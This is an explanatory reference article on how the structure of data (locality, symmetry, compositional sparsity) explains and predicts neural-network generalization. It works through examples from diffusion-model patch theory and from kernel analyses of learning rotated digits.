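# What the structure of data predicts about how AI generalizes beyond its training data

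## What is a structure-of-data explanation, and what can it predict?

A neural network is a computer program with many adjustable values, called parameters, which training sets by reducing the program's errors on a collection of examples. Generalization is the network's performance on cases outside that collection. Networks often generalize well, and structure-of-data explanations attribute this to regularities in the data rather than to the program: influences are mostly local, many transformations leave the relevant facts unchanged, and wholes are made of parts that recur elsewhere.

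Structure-of-data explanations address how networks can learn from so few examples. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) considers a learner that assumes only that similar inputs have similar answers. Such a learner needs a training example near every case it may meet. With $P$ examples and $d$ input values (the pixels of a picture, say), the typical distance between neighbouring examples shrinks only as $P^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many examples. For a picture of just 100 pixels, that is a factor of about $10^{30}$. This growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. Networks learn from real pictures with far more than 100 pixels, so the data must have some structure that makes the task easier.

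Most of the theory does not address whether the same structure also predicts what a network will do with unfamiliar cases.

### The basic terms

A network's training distribution is the range of cases its training examples are drawn from and how often each case occurs. For photo-sorting software, it might include many dogs on grass, a few on sand and none on an operating table. A case is out of distribution if it appears rarely or never in the training distribution, like the dog on the operating table. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) repeats the standard example of a network that recognizes cows in typical pictures but may miss a cow on a beach, which suggests that it was using grass as a cue. Textbook measures of generalization miss such failures. Favero, for example, follows the usual practice of defining generalization error as the average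 error on new examples from the training distribution.

An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6 with 8, though infinitely many formulas fit those three numbers and give a different fourth. A representation is the pattern of internal activity with which a network encodes an input. Photo software can group pictures of the same person because that person's face produces similar patterns each time.

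Locality means that each part of the data depends mostly on nearby parts. For example, the temperature in one village is a good guide to the temperature in the next village, but a very poor guide to the temperature on another continent. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves the relevant facts unchanged. In Favero's example, a picture of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel moves a few places. The picture's orbit is the set of all its shifted copies. A function is invariant under the shift if its output stays the same, as the label "cat" does, and equivariant if its output moves in step with the input, as an outline traced around the cat does. Data have compositional structure if they consist of simpler parts that recur in other combinations, as words do in sentences.

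Engineers sometimes build these regularities into the network. A convolutional network applies small filters to a picture, which exploits locality, and uses the same filters at every position, which exploits the shift symmetry.

### What Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argued

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, make a version of this argument from physics. A greyscale picture with a million pixels and 256 shades per pixel can take $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ forms, and an arbitrary rule for the probability that a picture shows a cat would need a separate number for each. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of parameters can do this task. They argue that this is possible because the rules people care about are a minute fraction of all possible rules, and physics tends to produce rules of the kind small networks can compute.

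Their example of a microphone shows how much locality and symmetry can simplify a formula. The microphone records the air pressure at $n$ successive moments, and the formula gives the probability of any recording. If the negative logarithm of the probability is a quadratic polynomial in the $n$ pressures, the formula has $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ coefficients. Locality, here the assumption that each moment interacts directly only with its neighbours, reduces them to $2n$. Symmetry under shifts in time makes the coefficients the same at every moment, which leaves 3. For a recording of 1,000 moments, the count falls from 501,501 to 2,000 with locality, and then to 3 with symmetry.

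"Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?" explains the value of depth, meaning many stacked layers, by how data are generated. A picture of a pet results from a chain of steps: cat or dog, then colouring and posture, then a two-dimensional image, then a background. A deep network can undo these steps one at a time. Doing the same computation in a single hidden layer can require far more neurons. In the paper's construction, a deep network multiplies 32 numbers with 160 neurons, while a network with one hidden layer needs 4,294,967,296.

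This argument concerns the size of network that a task requires. Lin and colleagues distinguish expressibility (which functions a network can compute), efficiency (how many neurons and parameters that takes) and learnability (how quickly training finds good parameters), and they say their paper is about the first two. Their argument shows that a small network could perform the task, but not which function training will find among those the network can compute. By itself, it also doesn't address data from a new distribution.

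### A property that right and wrong answers share

Later work defined compositional structure exactly. A function of $d$ inputs is compositionally sparse if it can be built from simpler functions that each take at most a fixed number of inputs, however large $d$ becomes, and if the number of these functions grows no faster than a polynomial in $d$. A knockout tournament is similar, since it reduces eight players to one winner through seven matches of two players each.

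In *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017) worked out what a network gains from matching such a structure. For approximating functions of eight inputs with one bounded derivative to an accuracy of 0.1, their bounds give, ignoring constants, on the order of $10^8$ units for a network with one hidden layer and about 700 for a deep network wired like the tournament. The gain comes mainly from locality at each level, rather than from reusing the same filter everywhere, which is how convolutional networks exploit symmetry.

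Every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, according to a theorem in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions* (Poggio and Fraser, 2024). "Efficiently computable" means that a computer can evaluate the function in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. For functions of real numbers, the theorem also requires Lipschitz continuity, a cap on how fast the output can change. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) explains the result by noting that each step of a Turing machine depends on only a few symbols. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. A program that runs for $T$ steps can be converted into a circuit of roughly $T \log T$ logic gates. Any gate with $k > 2$ inputs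 can then be replaced by a tree of $k-1$ two-input gates, so an AND of twelve values becomes eleven ANDs of two. The result is a network of polynomial size in which each part takes at most two inputs.

The theorem supports the claim that deep networks can represent useful functions, but it is less helpful for forecasting because wrong answers are efficiently computable too. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a classifier of cats and dogs whose training pictures all happen to have a red top-left pixel. One rule labels cats and dogs correctly. Another does the same when that pixel is red but swaps the labels when it is yellow. Both rules fit every training picture, but they disagree on every picture where the pixel is yellow. If the correct rule is efficiently computable, so is the other, which adds only a pixel check and a swap. By the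 theorem, both are then compositionally sparse, so compositional sparsity alone doesn't distinguish them. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective: Sparse Compositionality and Efficiently Computable Intelligence*, concludes more generally that any function an AI model realizes must have a compositionally sparse representation, which would include the functions it realizes when it is wrong.

The sensible rule is slightly simpler, but Aaronson and colleagues judge the two nearly equally easy to represent in a network. They connect the case to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green until the start of 2030 and blue afterwards, so every emerald observed so far fits "grue" as well as it fits "green". "Grue" looks contrived to an English speaker, but someone whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green) would need a date to define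 "green". Which rule is simpler therefore depends on the learner's vocabulary, which is part of its inductive bias.

Compositional sparsity alone therefore rarely narrows the possible extrapolations to one. A similar problem is familiar in machine learning practice. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) notes that models with similar accuracy on held-out data can differ substantially out of distribution, and lists the training run's random seed as one source of this variation.

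### Three conditions for a prediction

An explanation of past success becomes a prediction about new cases only if three things are true:

1. The structure persists in the new setting.
2. The network has captured it.
3. It settles the question asked.

This test is this reference's own analysis; none of the works above states it.

A regularity in the training data can fail without warning on new data. Cows usually appear with grass in pictures of pastures but not in pictures of beaches, while the arrangement of a cow's head, legs and body stays the same. Aaronson and colleagues state exactly what must persist for sparse rules, which depend on at most $k$ of the $n$ available features. Their theorem requires on the order of $(v + k\log n)/\epsilon$ training examples, up to logarithmic factors, where $v$ measures how rich the family of rules is. With high probability, every sparse rule in the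 family that fits those examples then has error at most $\epsilon$ on any new distribution that matches the old one on the features used by the true rule or by the learned rule. Everything else may change arbitrarily. In the pixel example, the true rule ignores the corner but the perverse rule uses it, so the guarantee no longer holds if the corner's colour changes. Applying the guarantee therefore requires knowing something about what the network learned, as well as about the world.

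A network may fail to capture the structure of its data even when a good representation exists. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) makes this point about compositionally sparse functions, which deep networks can represent efficiently but may not be able to learn efficiently. Danhofer and colleagues cite the result that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which much of cryptography rests), then some polynomial-size circuits cannot be learned efficiently from input-output examples alone. Many narrower classes are learnable, and real tasks may well belong to them. But Poggio and Fraser add that a function usually has several sparse decompositions, and they leave open whether training can find a network that matches one. Capture is more likely when designers build the structure into the network, as they do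 in convolutional networks.

The requirement that the data's structure determine the answer is the easiest to overlook, because a network can fully meet the other two requirements and still leave the forecaster unable to make a prediction.

### Red squares and blue circles

Suppose we train a classifier only on pictures of red squares, labeled class A, and blue circles, labeled class B. We then give it a picture of a blue square.

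Suppose a network is trained on red squares labelled A and blue circles labelled B, then shown a blue square. A colour rule puts the blue square in class B, and a shape rule puts it in class A. Both rules are local, because a small patch is enough to show a colour or a corner. Both are invariant under shifts, because moving the figure changes neither its colour nor its shape. Both are also compositional, since the colour rule combines many checks of single pixels and the shape rule assembles edges into corners and corners into a square. Even if the network has captured all this structure, and the blue square has it too, the structure does not decide between A and B. One labelled blue square would help decide, but a million more red squares and blue circles would not, because both rules fit all of them.

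Sparsity does not favour either rule, because each uses one feature if colour and shape count as two. If the intended rule is shape and the learned rule is colour, the theorem of Aaronson and colleagues does not apply either, because it requires colour and shape to occur together in the new data about as they did in training, and blue squares never occurred in training. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025) gives a similar example with three classes: red squares, green triangles and blue triangles. A classifier can reach zero training error using colour alone, but it will then classify a red triangle as a red square.

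If a network is trained only on red squares and blue circles, the data don't determine whether it will classify a blue square by colour or by shape. That depends on the network. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) observes that a network can identify a colour category from a single pixel of that colour, which is much simpler than representing a shape. This favours the colour rule. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports the opposite preference in Inception, a large image classifier trained on the photo collection ImageNet. Each trial compared a probe picture with two others, one of the same shape and one of the same colour, and counted whichever was closer in the network's representation as its choice. Inception chose the shape match in 68% of trials on one set of pictures and 97% on another. The two results don't contradict each other, because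 they come from different networks and different tests. They do suggest that predicting how a network will classify the blue square requires knowing its architecture and what it learned before, neither of which can be found in the red squares and blue circles. The same ambiguity can arise when two goals earn equal reward throughout training.

The example was deliberately chosen to be hard for structure-of-data explanations, and many questions are easier. Where all three conditions hold, locality predicts that a network will handle a new input correctly if each small neighbourhood of it is familiar. Symmetry predicts that a correct answer for one member of an orbit will carry over to members left out of training. Compositional structure predicts that a network will handle new combinations of parts it has met separately, given enough examples to learn the parts and the rules for joining them.

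## What does locality predict about novel outputs?

Locality gives unusually detailed predictions about diffusion models, which are image generators that turn random noise into pictures. Many of these pictures don't resemble any single training picture. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) combines locality with shift symmetry to calculate, pixel by pixel, which new picture certain small networks will produce from a given sample of noise.

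### How a diffusion model works

Training starts by adding noise to pictures. If $y$ is the list of pixel values in a training picture, its noisy version at time $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,y + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\eta .$$

Here $\eta$ is a list of independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $a_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as $t$ increases. The picture fades while the noise grows, until only noise remains.

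The network learns to estimate the noise in noisy pictures. Its estimate also gives the score $s_t(x)$, the gradient of the log probability of a noisy picture $x$. Changing the pixels in the direction of the score increases the picture's probability fastest. The score equals the average noise in noisy pictures identical to $x$, multiplied by $-1/\sqrt{1-a_t}$, so following the score amounts to removing noise.

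To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the process in reverse. At each small step, it moves the pixels along the score and enlarges their values slightly to undo the fading. In the version that Kamb and Ganguli mainly studied, the reverse process adds no further randomness, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. This lets researchers test a theory one picture at a time.

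### Why the ideal score only reproduces training pictures

The ideal score is the one that minimizes the training error. For a finite training set $D$, it has an exact formula:

$$s_t(x)=\frac{1}{1-a_t}\sum_{y\in D}\left(\sqrt{a_t}\,y-x\right)W_t(y\mid x),$$

$$W_t(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(-\|x-\sqrt{a_t}\,y\|^2/2(1-a_t)\right)}{\sum_{y'\in D}\exp\left(-\|x-\sqrt{a_t}\,y'\|^2/2(1-a_t)\right)}.$$

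Each training picture $y$ pulls the noisy picture $x$ towards a faded copy of itself, with a weight $W_t(y\mid x)$ equal to the probability that $x$ is a noisy version of $y$ rather than of another training picture. If the squared distances from $x$ to two faded training pictures are 10 and 12, the weights are 88% and 12% when the noise variance $1-a_t$ is 0.5. When the variance is 0.05, the weight of the more distant picture is about two in a billion. Moving towards a training picture also raises that picture's weight, which strengthens the pull. By the end, one training picture has all the weight and the output is a copy of it.

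A diffusion model that did its training task perfectly would therefore never produce anything new. Real diffusion models do produce new pictures, so they must learn the ideal score imperfectly. Most errors in the score would produce nonsense, so a theory has to explain why the errors these networks make produce sensible pictures.

### From whole pictures to patches

Kamb and Ganguli argue that a convolutional network can't represent the ideal score because its filters make it local and equivariant under shifts. They worked out the best approximation to the ideal score, in mean squared error, under each constraint and under both together.

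Equivariance alone leaves the formula unchanged but expands the training set to include every shifted copy of each picture. The model can then produce only those copies.

With locality alone, each pixel has its own set of weights. Its score depends only on the patch around it, which the formula compares with the patches at the same position in the training pictures. Two distant pixels can therefore move towards different training pictures.

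With both constraints, patches from every position become candidates. The score at pixel $p$ is

$$s_t(x)_p=\frac{1}{1-a_t}\sum_{y\in P(D)}\left(\sqrt{a_t}\,y_0-x_p\right)W_t(y\mid x_{\Omega_p}),$$

where $P(D)$ is the set of all patches in the training pictures, $y_0$ is the central pixel of patch $y$, and $x_{\Omega_p}$ is the patch of the noisy picture around $p$. The weights have the same form as before but compare patches instead of whole pictures.

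Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. They prove that if the reverse process converges, each pixel of the final image equals the central pixel of the training patch closest to that pixel's surroundings.

Suppose the only training picture is a strip of six pixels, 000111, whose ends join to form a ring. A model that memorizes can produce only that strip. Equivariance alone allows six strips, the original and its five shifted copies. Locality alone allows only the original, because each position has only one training patch to copy.

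A looser rule requires only that every three-pixel window of the output occur somewhere in the training strip. The ring contains 000, 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, but not 010 or 101, so the rule forbids only isolated pixels, those that differ from both neighbors. That leaves 20 strips: one of all 0s, one of all 1s, and six positions each for a block of two, three or four 1s. The theorem allows the same 20, because 010 and 101 are each equally close to three training windows and so have no unique best match.

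The number of strips the three-pixel rule allows grows quickly with their length. If the training strip is a ring of 24 pixels, half 0s and half 1s, memorizing gives 1 strip and shifting gives 24, but the three-pixel rule allows 103,684.

The training strip and its shifted copies all have three 1s, but 14 of the 20 strips have a different number. Whether those 14 are creative or mistaken depends on what the strip represents. If a strip must have exactly three 1s, the three-pixel windows aren't enough to determine whether an output is correct, and the third condition for a prediction isn't met.

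Kamb and Ganguli's toy example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. With 3×3-pixel patches, the theory allows any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch. These pictures can contain borders between black and white, which neither training picture has. An output patch therefore needs a closest match in the training set, but it doesn't have to be an exact copy.

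### How well the theory predicts trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on four collections of small pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and CelebA (faces). They trained two kinds of convolutional network: a ResNet with a view of at most 17×17 pixels, and a U-Net, which also processes the picture at coarser scales and can draw on all of it. They then compared the pictures that the theory and each network produced from the same 100 samples of starting noise.

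The measure of agreement, $r^2$, is 1 for a perfect match. For the ResNet, the median was 0.94 on MNIST and FashionMNIST, 0.95 on CIFAR10 and 0.96 on CelebA. The ideal score, which can only produce training pictures, reached 0.42 to 0.68 on the same tests. For the U-Net, the better version of the theory reached 0.89 to 0.93.

The theory doesn't predict the width of the patches. For each step of the reverse process, Kamb and Ganguli chose the width that best reproduced the trained network's noise estimates. The patches started large and shrank to 3×3 pixels. This makes the theory less useful for forecasting, because someone must train and measure the network first. But a single width per step can't encode the details of 100 different pictures, so the close agreement is still strong evidence for the patch mechanism.

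The theory also predicts a familiar mistake, which is drawing the wrong number of limbs. The networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the theory often produced the same mistakes from the same noise. Late in the reverse process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each region develops into a leg or a sleeve without any information about how many the garment already has. The total can therefore be wrong even when every small part looks right, as with the number of 1s in the strip.

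**Borders.** Convolutional networks usually surround a picture with a frame of zeros. The network can use these zeros to locate a patch that overlaps the frame, which breaks the shift symmetry near the border. Kamb and Ganguli therefore let interior patches match training patches from anywhere in the interior, but let edge patches match only those at the same distance from the same edge. Corner patches can match only those in exactly the same place. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) expresses this rule as four sets of permitted shifts, for interior patches, horizontal edges, vertical edges and corners.

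Borders affect the whole image. When Kamb and Ganguli removed the frame and joined opposite edges, both the theory and the network trained on MNIST produced images that looked less like single digits and more like textures. The median $r^2$ between the theory's images and the network's fell from 0.94 to 0.77.

On CelebA, the U-Net behaved as if it had position information throughout the picture. The version of the theory that compares patches only at the same position predicted its outputs better than the version that allows shifts (median 0.90 versus 0.85). For the ResNet, the version that allows shifts did better. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that the U-Net's wide view lets it work out positions from the border, which helps with faces because eyes and mouths appear in similar places.

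**Attention.** Many image generators include self-attention layers, which let each part of the picture use information from every other part. These layers violate the theory's assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli nevertheless applied the theory to a U-Net with attention that others had trained on CIFAR10, keeping the patch widths they had chosen for the ResNet. The median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal score.

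Some of the attention model's outputs were incoherent and looked much like the predicted mosaic, while others were coherent and looked little like it. In the largest group, the model seemed to turn the mosaic into a coherent object, often by separating a foreground shape from a smoother background. Attention therefore seems to supply some of the large-scale organization that local patches lack, but the theory doesn't predict which object will appear.

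Local denoising may also be impossible at some points in the reverse process. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) divides this process into an early and a late phase, with a narrow transition between them. Local denoisers can work in both phases but must fail during the transition. Experiments on MNIST found such a transition.

Locality also predicts how structure spreads during generation. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, used a method from physics that keeps only the terms that matter over long distances. In their equation, statistical dependence between pixels spreads much as heat does early in the reverse process. For it to reach twice as far, $a_t$ must quadruple. They found the predicted pattern in a simple artificial dataset and in MNIST.

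### Does the locality come from the network or the data?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the convolutional network, but Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute it to correlations between pixels in the training pictures. They point out that transformers also generate new pictures, though they have no built-in restriction to nearby pixels. Even a U-Net can usually draw on the whole picture, so its design doesn't explain why it would use only a small patch.

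Their argument starts with the Wiener filter, the best denoiser whose output is a linear function of its input. The filter splits a picture into principal components, which are patterns of variation across the training set. If a component has variance $\lambda^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the filter keeps a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2+\sigma^2}$$

of that component. With noise variance 1, it keeps 90% of a component with variance 9 but only 9% of a component with variance 0.1.

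This calculation also determines how much each output pixel depends on each input pixel, which Lukoianov and colleagues call the sensitivity field. In varied photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated, so a pixel's neighbours help the filter estimate its true value when noise is heavy. As the noise falls, the pixel's own value becomes more reliable and the field shrinks. The training data may thus explain the shrinking patches that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure.

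Lukoianov and colleagues found that on CIFAR10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar sensitivity fields, and both resembled the Wiener filter's. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of centred faces, they found that a convolutional U-Net's fields varied with position and linked distant features. For example, a pixel near one eye could depend on pixels around the other.

They also changed the data while keeping the network design the same. They added a faint letter W to every CIFAR10 picture, always in the same place but in a random colour, which made pixels along the W correlated without changing the average picture. When they trained a new U-Net from scratch on these pictures, a W appeared in its sensitivity field once the noise was low enough. This is the most direct evidence that the data can determine the pattern, since a preference for nearby pixels would not produce a W.

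Finally, they replaced the fitted square patches with regions calculated from pixel correlations and compared the predictions with the outputs of a trained U-Net without attention. The table gives the $r^2$ values from the final version of their paper. A negative value means the prediction was worse than using the average pixel value.

| Method | CIFAR10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
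| Ideal score | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Square patches with fitted widths | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Regions calculated from pixel correlations | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second network with different starting parameters | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The values for square patches are far below those that Kamb and Ganguli reported, but the two studies used different networks and test procedures, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Within the table, regions calculated from the data do better than square patches on all three collections, so pixel correlations matter. On MNIST, however, these regions leave about half of the variation unexplained, while a second trained network reproduces nearly all of it, so pixel correlations don't capture everything the network has learned. Lukoianov and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses only correlations between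 pairs of pixels and assumes the same sensitivity field for every input.

Other work supports a large role for the data. In *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, Wang and Vastola (2025) found that learned scores consist mostly of a linear part that depends on the data's average and correlations. This let them replace the first 20–30% of the generation steps with a formula without losing quality. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) adopts the same explanation and argues that masking parts of pictures during training changes the correlations and therefore the pattern of locality.

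The network's design still matters. In a single step, a ResNet with a maximum view of 17×17 pixels can't link two eyes that are farther apart than that, however strongly the data correlate them. In Kamb and Ganguli's tests, the ResNet's faces were also less structured than the U-Net's. The best reading is that the design limits which pixels a network can use, and the correlations in the data largely determine which of those it uses.

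If locality came only from the network's design, patch widths measured on one dataset should work on another, but if it comes from the data, a forecaster must recalculate the regions for each new dataset. Square patches are a reasonable approximation for varied photographs, but on CelebA-HQ they erased eyes and blurred facial features. A forecaster who has the new training set can calculate its correlations before training a network, instead of measuring patch widths afterwards.

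A trained network keeps the dependencies it learned from its training pictures, even if the test pictures differ. A network trained on centred faces might therefore link the wrong pixels when a face is off-centre. Building equivariance into the network would remove its dependence on position, but also a useful cue wherever position matters.

Whether a diffusion model copies its training pictures depends partly on how long it trains, so locality and pixel correlations don't fully explain why these models avoid copying. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) trained a U-Net on 2,048 pictures from CIFAR10. It first generated new pictures and, after longer training, near-copies of the training pictures. The network's design and the data stayed the same, so the longer training caused the change. In their experiments, the time before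 memorization began grew in proportion to the number of training pictures. They conclude that large models rarely memorize much because training stops long before memorization begins. A forecast based on patches therefore also has to specify how long training lasts.

### The same mechanism in discrete data

The formulas above apply to continuous pixel values. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to tokens, each of which takes one of $K$ values. In uniform discrete diffusion, each token keeps its value with probability $\alpha_t$ and otherwise receives one of the $K$ values at random.

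Under locality and equivariance, the best prediction for a token is again a weighted vote among training patches. The weight of a patch is proportional to $e^{-\beta_t d}$, where $d$ is the number of positions at which it differs from the noisy patch and

$$\beta_t=\log\left(1+\frac{\alpha_t K}{1-\alpha_t}\right).$$

For black-and-white pixels, each additional mismatch divides a patch's weight by 3 when $\alpha_t=0.5$ and by 19 when $\alpha_t=0.9$. As the noise disappears, the closest patches get nearly all the weight, as they do for continuous pixel values.

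Bechara and colleagues tested this on versions of MNIST and CIFAR10 with few pixel values, using 5,000 training pictures. On black-and-white MNIST with 5×5 patches, the formula and the trained network agreed on the most likely value 99% of the time. On CIFAR10 with eight values, agreement fell from 92% for 3×3 patches to 82% for 7×7 patches. A 3×3 patch has $8^9$, or about 134 million, possible forms, while a 7×7 patch has $8^{49}$, or about $10^{44}$. The training set covers a much smaller share of the possible 7×7 patches, so the network must often respond to patches that don't closely resemble any training patch. The gap between the formula and the network shrank as the training set grew.

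The theory works less well for masked diffusion, which hides tokens instead of changing them. Every visible token is correct, so the ideal local formula uses only training patches that match them all exactly. If no patch matches, it gives no prediction, whereas trained networks still make sensible ones. Bechara and colleagues described this behaviour by giving imperfect matches some weight, but they had to fit the mismatch penalty to the trained network. They analyzed only local, equivariant models and left more general attention-based models for future work.

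### New outputs and unfamiliar inputs

The successful predictions are for small models and small images, mostly 28 or 32 pixels wide. Patches are only one level of structure, and diffusion models trained on hierarchical data can also recombine larger parts. The drop from about 0.95 to 0.77 on CIFAR10 when the network has attention suggests that a theory of local patches will explain less about generators that organize whole scenes.

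Producing a new output also differs from handling an input from a new distribution. When a diffusion model generates a picture, it starts from the same kind of noise it was trained on and performs the same task. Nothing is out of distribution, yet the picture can be unlike any in the training data.

Lukoianov and colleagues came closer to testing new inputs by adding a little noise to CIFAR10 pictures that were not in the training set. The trained network removed the noise and kept most of each picture's structure, while the ideal denoiser replaced each picture with the nearest training picture. This shows that the network can handle unseen pictures, but the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had similar correlations.

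The rule that lets the six-pixel model generate 19 new strips can also make it erase real features when the data distribution changes. Suppose a model trained on 000111 receives the strip 000100, in which the isolated 1 is correct. The window 010 never occurred in training, so the best local, equivariant denoiser would tend to treat the 1 as noise and return 000000.

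## Do networks extend a symmetry to cases they have not seen?

The local diffusion models of the previous section treat every position in a picture alike because their designers built that symmetry in. A network must learn most symmetries from its training examples alone. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) ask whether a standard network trained on some classes in every pose will recognize another class in a pose missing from that class's training examples. They give the example of a child who handles toys from every side but sees heavy furniture in only a few positions.

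Turning an object doesn't change what it is, so the symmetry still holds in an unseen pose and determines the label, which must be the same as for the other poses. Success therefore depends on whether the network has captured the symmetry, which is the remaining condition for a prediction.

### Rotated digits

Perin and Deny rotated each handwritten digit in MNIST through a full circle in equal steps, for example eight steps of 45 degrees. They then chose one digit, such as 5, and removed every upright 5 from the training set. The training set still included 5s at the other seven angles and the other nine digits at all eight. An ordinary test used a random tenth of the remaining pictures, and a second test used only the upright 5s. They repeated the experiment for each of the ten digits.

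They trained a multilayer perceptron (in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next), a convolutional network, and a vision transformer (which cuts a picture into patches and relates them through attention). All three did about as well on the ordinary test as on their training pictures, but considerably worse on the left-out pose, even though they had seen the same handwritten 5s at other angles.

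Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, although some networks suddenly begin to generalize long after they have fitted their training examples. Adding more angles helped, and with enough of them these networks classified the left-out digits correctly.

Rotation isn't a perfect symmetry of digits, since an upside-down 9 looks like a 6, but this seriously affects only those two of the ten classes.

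The gain from extra angles might come from the networks learning more about rotation, or from the nearest 5 seen in training being closer to upright. With eight angles, that 5 is 45 degrees away, and with 36 it is 10. Perin and Deny's theory supports the second explanation.

### Predicting from similarity

The theory uses kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training input. A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a formula for the similarity of two inputs. The prediction is

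$$f(x)=\sum_j w_j\,k(x,x_j),$$

where the sum runs over the training inputs $x_j$. The weights $w_j$ are those that make $f$ reproduce every training label.

Kernel regression describes a neural network exactly in one idealized case. If the hidden layers are infinitely wide, the starting parameters are random with a suitable scale, and training reduces the squared error by gradient descent, then the network's prediction, averaged over random starts, equals that of kernel regression. The kernel measures how similar two inputs are. It is determined by the network's architecture and doesn't change during training, so training can't adapt it to a symmetry in the data.

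Take the simplest case: one picture of a 4 and one of a 7, each in $N$ poses, with label $+1$ for the 4s and $-1$ for the 7s. Place the $2N$ pictures around a ring so that the two digits alternate. Rotating two pictures by the same angle leaves their similarity unchanged. If the two digits are also evenly interleaved, similarity depends only on how many places apart two pictures are on the ring. For two poses of each digit, the table of similarities is

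$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&b&a&b\\ b&1&b&a\\ a&b&1&b\\ b&a&b&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $a$ is the similarity between the two poses of one digit, and $b$ is the similarity between pictures of different digits. The matrix is circulant, which means that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front.

Circulant matrices are easy to analyze because they act simply on waves. A Fourier mode is a wave that completes a whole number of cycles around the ring. Multiplying it by a circulant matrix only rescales it, and the scale factor is called an eigenvalue. If $c_j$ is the similarity of pictures $j$ places apart, the eigenvalue for $k$ cycles is

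$$\lambda_k=\sum_{j=0}^{2N-1}c_j\cos\left(\frac{\pi jk}{N}\right).$$

The mode with $k=0$ is constant around the ring. The mode with the highest frequency, $k=N$, is $+1,-1,+1,-1,\dots$, the same pattern as the labels.

### The error on a missing pose

Suppose we remove one picture whose label is $+1$, and the regression predicts $1-\varepsilon$ for it, so that $\varepsilon$ is the error. The values of $f$ around the whole ring are then $s-\varepsilon e$, where $s$ is the alternating pattern and $e$ is 1 at the missing picture and 0 elsewhere.

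These values also equal $Kw$. The missing picture isn't a training example, so its weight in $w$ is zero. The entry of $K^{-1}(s-\varepsilon e)$ at the missing picture must therefore be zero, which leaves two numbers to find:

- The pattern $s$ is a Fourier mode, so $K^{-1}s=s/\lambda_N$. Its entry at the missing picture is $1/\lambda_N$.
- The entry of $K^{-1}e$ at the missing picture is a diagonal entry of $K^{-1}$. The inverse of a circulant matrix is also circulant, so all its diagonal entries are equal. Each is the average of the inverse eigenvalues, written $\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle$.

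Hence $1/\lambda_N-\varepsilon\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle=0$, and

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle}.$$

Perin and Deny call this the spectral error. The predicted sign, and therefore the classification, is right when $\varepsilon$ is less than 1.

The table works through the case of four pictures, with a similarity of 0.3 between the two poses of each digit.

| | Cross-class similarity 0.6 | Cross-class similarity 0.1 |
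|---|---:|---:|
| $\lambda_0=1+a+2b$ | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| $\lambda_1=\lambda_3=1-a$ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| $\lambda_2=1+a-2b$ | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Inverse of $\lambda_2$ | 10 | 0.91 |
| Mean inverse eigenvalue | 3.31 | 1.11 |
| Spectral error | 3.02 | 0.82 |
| Prediction (correct label: 1) | −2.02 | 0.18 |

Both columns have the same symmetry, and both training sets contain every pose of the other digit. Those poses only add neighbours that have the wrong label, and do not establish that rotation is harmless. In the first column, the two pictures of the other digit contribute −3.31 to the prediction, and the remaining picture of the correct digit contributes 1.29.

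If the same-class similarity is 0.3, the sign changes when the cross-class similarity is about 0.21. This threshold is below 0.3 because the missing picture has two neighbours from the wrong class and only one from its own.

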